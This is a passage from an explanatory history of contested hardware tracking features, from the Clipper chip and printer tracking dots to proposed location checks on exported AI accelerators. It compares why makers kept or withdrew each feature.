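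Privacy groups led the protests against Clipper and the Pentium III serial number, but they have had little visible part in this dispute. The security arguments against the bill have come mainly from Nvidia, trade associations and policy groups such as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. One likely reason is that the bill affects nobody American privacy campaigners usually defend. It covers data-centre equipment, and the June 2026 text excludes chips inside the United States, so the companies being tracked are foreign and have no vote there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three measures, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", a proposal that would have caused an uproar if applied to phones.

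Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring a licence to operate advanced processors, with each chip checking its licence before it connects. Tracking under the Chip Security Act could show that a chip was in the wrong country but could not switch it off, which Foster evidently regards as a gap. Depending on the details, a chip that failed the licence check might be useless, which would in effect make the licence a kill switch. The new bill would need its own vote in Congress, so it would not mean that the disclaimer in the current bill had failed. But because Foster is one of the current bill's two lead sponsors in the House, his new bill would strongly support the argument that tracking was only a first step.

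### The defence package

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and the two related measures in the final defence package, shortly before his committee questioned Huang in public. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed from the congressional leaders, and that the bills had changed little in the negotiations. According to Eastland, the act would make the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced chips sent abroad.

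A year earlier, Nvidia had succeeded at this stage, leading a lobbying effort with White House backing that removed the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. That act would have given American customers first call on AI chips. Nvidia was in a weaker position to do the same in 2026, because it had just imposed on its overseas customers much of what the Chip Security Act would require. Its statement after the hearing promoted Fleet Intelligence as a new technology.

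As of early December 2026, the act is not law. Negotiators expect to publish the package within days, after which both chambers must pass it and Trump must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Once the act took effect, Commerce would still have to write the rules. If the final text follows the June amendment, the rules would be due within a year, and Commerce would decide whether a timing server or a human inspector checks most exported chips.

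## What decided whether a feature was accepted or withdrawn

Intel decided to drop the Pentium III's serial number about fifteen months after announcing it. Makers of colour laser printers have been adding serial numbers to printed pages since the 1980s, and most still do. Printers are the strongest evidence against the idea that people eventually get rid of identifiers they dislike.

### Tracking dots on colour printouts

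In the 1980s several countries were uneasy about letting Xerox sell colour copiers that could copy banknotes. Xerox responded with a chip that prints the machine's serial number on every page in tiny yellow dots. Xerox researcher Peter Crean called it "a trail back to you, like a license plate" in a November 2004 *PC World* story that IT World Canada reprinted. Other makers adopted the idea. The chip sits next to the laser, and anyone who tried to disable it would probably break the printer. The dots cover less than a thousandth of the page, and few people notice them except under blue light, which makes them look black.

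The public first heard of color printers' tracking dots in October 2004, when *PC World* reported that Dutch railway police were using them to trace forged train tickets. According to Linux Journal's *Seeing yellow over color printer tracking devices*, Toshiba's documentation mentioned an unspecified tracking device, but most printer makers told customers nothing.

The EFF asked its supporters for test pages, and they came from schools, physics laboratories and ice cream parlours in about a dozen countries. In October 2005 EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* announced that a team had learned to read the dots from one Xerox line, the DocuColor. The team included Seth Schoen, who had proposed the owner override for the TPM. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats all over the page:

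1. Below the top row, the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Adding up the rows that have a dot gives the column's number.
2. Three or four columns hold the serial number, two digits in each. For 00654321 they hold 00, 65, 43 and 21. The 65 is a dot in the row worth 64 and another in the row worth 1.
3. The top row catches misreadings. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise have an even number of dots, so the 65 gets a third.
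4. Other columns hold the date and time of printing.

A serial number identifies a printer, not a person, so the Secret Service, the US agency that investigates counterfeiting, reads the number from a forged note and asks the maker who bought the machine. The EFF noted that distributors often keep such records too. If the printer is in a copy shop, like those the EFF tested in San Francisco, the number identifies only the shop.

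The dots were justified on the grounds that counterfeiters had moved to office machines. In *Privacy worries?*, a 2005 column, a Secret Service spokesman said that the share of counterfeit currency made on copiers and printers had risen from 1 to 56 per cent in ten years. Xerox was already adding dots throughout that decade, so the figure is better evidence that the problem was growing than that the dots worked. Xerox told the EFF that it identified only machines suspected of printing currency. But InformationWeek's *MIT Group Sees 'Yellow' Over Secret Service Involvement In Tracking Printed Documents* reported that police had also used dots to find murderers and the writers of ransom notes. Few people would object to those uses, but they already went beyond counterfeiting, and no law limited what the dots could be used for. The EFF worried most that they would be used to trace anonymous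 political pamphlets.

A man asked his printer's maker how to turn off the tracking dots, and Secret Service agents then visited him to ask why he did not want to be tracked. In response, a group at the MIT Media Lab started a campaign called Seeing Yellow in 2007. Almost 12,000 people contacted their printer makers in under ten days, and some tried to return their printers. Benjamin Mako Hill, one of the organisers, found that most company representatives had never heard of the dots. In January 2008 the European Commission replied to a question from Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament. Frattini (2008), in *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, wrote that tracking could violate the right to privacy where it identified individuals, but that he knew of no specific law on it.

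Printer makers kept the yellow dots that identify their machines. In 2018 researchers in Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 makers, and wrote a program that scrambles the code by adding more dots. Most of the makers they approached refused to comment, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). The university also repeated reports that dots had exposed Reality Winner, an NSA contractor who leaked a classified report to a news site in 2017. The FBI affidavit by Garrick (2017), in *Criminal Complaint*, does not mention the dots. According to the affidavit, six people had printed the report, and only Winner had exchanged emails with the site from her work computer. Investigators may also have looked at the dots, but they did not need them to identify her.

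Owners usually still have no menu option to turn the dots off, according to Infobae's *Tu impresora te delata* (2026).

### The cases side by side

The table applies the five questions from the start of this history, and also shows whether buyers had an alternative and whether a law required the feature. "Kept" means the feature survived protest largely unchanged, and "accepted" means it met little protest. The table omits trains, buses and solar inverters because those disputes were mostly about particular makers.

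| Feature | Who controls it | Who benefits most | Default | Can the owner turn it off? | Can outsiders inspect it? | Could buyers go elsewhere? | Required by law? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | US government | Police | On | No | No | Yes | No | Withdrawn |
| Pentium III serial number | Any program on the PC | Websites, IT departments | On, then off | Yes, until restart | Yes | Partly | No | Changed, then withdrawn |
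| TPM, to 2015 | Owner | Owner | Often off | Usually | Specification only | Yes | No | Kept |
| Server inventory number | Administrator | Administrator | Varies | Yes | Documentation only | Barely | No | Accepted |
| Management Engine | Intel | IT departments, Intel | On | Not officially | No | Barely | No | Kept |
| Phone lock | Owner and maker | Owner | Off, then on | Yes | Partly | Barely | In two US states | Accepted |
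| Deere's repair lock | Deere and dealers | Deere and dealers | On | No | No | Barely | No | Changed |
| HP's cartridge lock | HP | HP | On | No | No | Yes | No | Changed on some models |
| Windows 11 TPM rule | Microsoft | Owner, Microsoft | On | Only without official support | Partly | Barely | No | Kept, with later deadlines |
| Printer dots | Makers and police | Police | On | No | Partly, since 2005 | Unclear | No | Kept |
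| Location checks on accelerators | Nvidia | US government | Off, then on for some buyers | Not those buyers | Software only | Barely | Bill pending | Undecided |

### Benefit to the owner, and an off switch

Phone locks and the server number fit the simplest explanation, that people accept features that help them. The TPM fits less well. Most owners left it unused for a decade and tolerated it because it caused them no trouble. Complaints grew when Windows 11 required the chip for updates. The chip was at least as useful as before, but people now stood to lose working PCs. Printer dots do nothing for the owner, yet they have outlasted every other feature in the table. Owner benefit therefore helps predict how many people will complain, but it is a weaker guide to whether the maker will back down.

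An off switch does not explain which features lasted. The Pentium III's serial number had one from the first day, but Intel still withdrew it. The switch made the number less useful, because a bank could not rely on a number that most of its customers were hiding. The Management Engine and the printer dots had no official switch and stayed.

An off switch weakens a phone lock much less than it would weaken printer tracking dots, because owners want the lock on and lose its protection if they turn it off. It would defeat the purpose of the dots, since counterfeiters would be the first to turn them off, and smugglers would do the same with location checks. Designers of features that police the owner therefore can't offer an off switch, the compromise that calms owners most easily, without making the feature useless.

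### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy customers can leave for another seller, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Sellers take complaints more seriously when they think customers might leave. Clipper fits this pattern well, because companies warned that foreign buyers would go elsewhere and the government eventually believed them.

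Hirschman had warned that when every seller has the same fault, customers can move from one to another without any seller learning from it. That was true of the Management Engine by the time of the protests, but AMD had added its similar security processor only in about 2013. Intel had put the engine into nearly all its chipsets by 2008, so for about five years a buyer who objected could have bought an AMD PC with no close equivalent. Hardly anyone did so for that reason, because few people knew the engine was there. Even in 2017, when buyers did know, a laptop from Purism or an old machine running Libreboot was impractical for most of them. An alternative puts pressure on a maker only if buyers know why they might want it and can accept its drawbacks.

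The EFF published a list of printers it had tested, and found no yellow tracking dots from any of the 14 Oki or four Samsung machines on it. A worried buyer in 2007 could therefore choose one of these, though the EFF cautioned that a printer without visible dots might mark pages in some other way. By 2017 it thought all recent colour laser printers probably marked pages in some way. Some Seeing Yellow supporters had promised to buy the first printer that came with a guarantee against tracking. The EFF offered to publish a statement from any manufacturer that did not track its users, but its list includes no such statement.

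The Pentium III conflicts with this explanation in the opposite way. Intel dominated the market, but it still changed the default within hours of the boycott's start. The chip was not yet on sale, so complaints alone persuaded the company, probably because it gave up so little by changing the default.

### Secrecy and the maker's interest

Campaigners usually ask for openness, but people did not always accept features they could examine. The TPM had a published specification and the Pentium III's serial number had a manual, and both gave critics plenty to quote. The printer dots had neither, and nobody campaigned against them for twenty years. Secrecy probably helped them survive that long, because people could not object to dots they didn't know about.

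Secrecy does not explain why printer tracking dots drew so little opposition in the twenty years after 2005, when anyone could read the EFF's instructions for decoding them. The Winner case later put the dots in the news around the world. Many people still don't know about them, and those who do can rarely point to anyone the dots have harmed. The dots never slow a printer down or reject a cartridge, so everyday use gives owners no reason to object.

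Legal requirements also don't explain which features were accepted and which were withdrawn. Schneier (2014), in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, noted that no law required printer tracking dots or stopped makers from offering an opt-out, although documents the EFF obtained suggested a secret agreement between makers and governments. California required phone locks by law, but the biggest makers were already adopting them. The mandate for cars to have systems that prevent impaired driving has been delayed for years.

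The makers' commercial interests help explain which features survived. Clipper threatened American companies' foreign sales, whereas Xerox needed its dots to sell abroad because governments were reluctant to let its copiers in. In both cases, the outcome protected the sales that the companies wanted to keep. A maker gives way when the objectors are people it cannot risk upsetting and the concession is easy, as with Intel's default and HP's firmware. It holds out when the objectors have little leverage or when giving way would be difficult, as with the Management Engine and the Windows 11 processor list.

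Deere fits this explanation poorly. Its dealers earned money from the repair lock and farmers had few alternatives, so one would expect the company to resist change. It took federal and state lawsuits, a class action and new state laws to make it yield. Courts could be added to the list of those a company must avoid upsetting, but the explanation would then fit almost any outcome, and it would be useless for prediction unless somebody knew beforehand who would sue.

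### What people think of tracking

Philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* offers a theory of why some features cause anger and others do not. According to the theory, every setting has norms about which information is appropriate there and who may pass it to whom. For example, a doctor may not tell a patient's employer what the patient said in confidence. People feel that their privacy has been violated when information is shared in ways that break the norms of its setting, even if it was never secret.

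This theory explains the contrast between Intel's two serial numbers better than any difference in the hardware. Owners expect a technician to read the number of a faulty server, but they don't expect a bookshop and a health forum to compare the number of a home PC. It also explains why DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but objects to a government mandate, which it says would suggest that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. The check could be identical in both cases, but the customer would have a different idea of whom it served. The theory does not predict outcomes, though, since printer dots break the norms of anonymous pamphleteering as plainly as any feature in the table breaks its own, yet were not withdrawn.

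Surveys support the theory. Kirsten Martin, who studies technology ethics, and colleagues have used factorial vignettes, short scenarios in which the researchers vary details such as who collects the information. In four rounds between May 2013 and February 2014, 1,915 people rated 77,480 vignettes about mobile devices, about 40 each, and Martin found that expectations of privacy depended on the setting. In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum asked about location data in particular. People objected, for example, to the use of their location to find out whether they were voting, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Consumer views on third-party uses of personal location data vary, study shows*. Vignettes are more specific than asking whether someone is "concerned about privacy", to which almost anybody can answer yes. *Measuring Privacy*, also by Martin and Nissenbaum,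 showed that this general concern, and what people label "sensitive" information, change with the context and use.

That is a reason for caution about the 80 per cent who opposed Clipper "when informed" about it in 1994, and about a recent poll on AI chips. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reports that 64 per cent of 1,023 likely American voters wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips "when national security requires it", while 25 per cent preferred to maximise exports. The wording of the first option assumes that security requires the restriction. The institute's director said that voters put security first when the two aims "are framed as competing priorities". A question about the cost to American companies, or about American-made machines in the respondent's own office, might produce a different majority. The respondents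 were also judging controls on other people's chips, and there seems to be no published survey of the companies abroad that would have to run the software.

### Few cases, mostly noisy ones

Makers withdrew the feature in two of the table's ten settled cases, but this 20 per cent rate can't be applied to such features in general, because most of the cases were included for having caused a dispute. Phones, network cards and disks all carry identifiers that few people ever argued about, and adding fifty such features would bring the rate down to about 3 per cent. The IMEI and the server number are the only quiet features this history describes in detail, so it is much better evidence of how makers respond to protest than of how often protest occurs. The table also can't include features that are still secret, and in 2005 the EFF asked what other deals governments had made with manufacturers.

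Earlier cases also influenced later ones. The TPM's designers had watched the Pentium III dispute, and the designers of accelerator safeguards had read about Clipper. Later makers may therefore have avoided the mistakes that would have best tested an explanation of why features were accepted or withdrawn.

The outcomes look more settled in hindsight than they were at the time. Someone drawing up the table in 2003 would have listed the printer dots as accepted or, more likely, not known about them, and in 2008 the TPM looked like a feature that owners could ignore permanently. The companies' reasons are also partly guesswork, since Intel, Microsoft and Deere had an incentive to describe their decisions favorably. Explaining the outcomes by how much each concession hurt the company will always lead to the conclusion that companies made the concessions that hurt them least.

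### Where accelerators differ

A handful of very large companies buy most AI accelerators, and they can complain without a public campaign. They could obtain exceptions in private, as Dell's selected customers did with the Management Engine, so their public silence would be weak evidence of what they had accepted. The biggest American buyers also have the least reason to object, because the Chip Security Act would not apply to their chips at home and would let them vouch for those abroad. A smaller provider in Malaysia has less leverage with Nvidia and is more likely to have to prove where its chips are.

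Nearly all sellers opposed Clipper, but not all oppose tracking. In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). They argued that it would make American chip companies more competitive. A tracking requirement could also bring the six companies business.

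AI accelerators sit in data centres, where people don't write private letters or print pamphlets. Reading a chip's identity there breaks few norms in Nissenbaum's sense, which fits the quiet reception of the server inventory number. But companies still have things to keep secret there, such as when they are training a model. Data centres also employ engineers, who are much better placed than printer owners were to notice if Nvidia's software sent unexpected data.

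Foreign governments are the main objectors to location checks on AI chips, and they have more power than consumers did. A customer in 1999 could refuse to buy one PC, but Beijing can tell a whole industry to stop buying. China's limited supply of alternative chips makes this harder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Huawei cannot count on doing so again. Governments are also harder to satisfy, because an opt-out for owners or an apology like HP's would not help a ministry that wants its country to depend less on American chips. Xerox could satisfy the governments it was worried about by adding an identifier, but Nvidia may face conflicting demands, since the United States may block exports of chips without a location check and China may block imports of chips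 that have one.

Many people who use accelerators rent time on them from a cloud provider, which decides whether to install the software. Most of these customers could not say which chip ran their program or what data it sent, and the identifier leads to the provider rather than to them. They therefore have little reason to protest against a location check, and the provider has little reason to ask their opinion. An operating licence of the kind Representative Foster wants would affect them more directly, because their work would stop if the provider's chips did.
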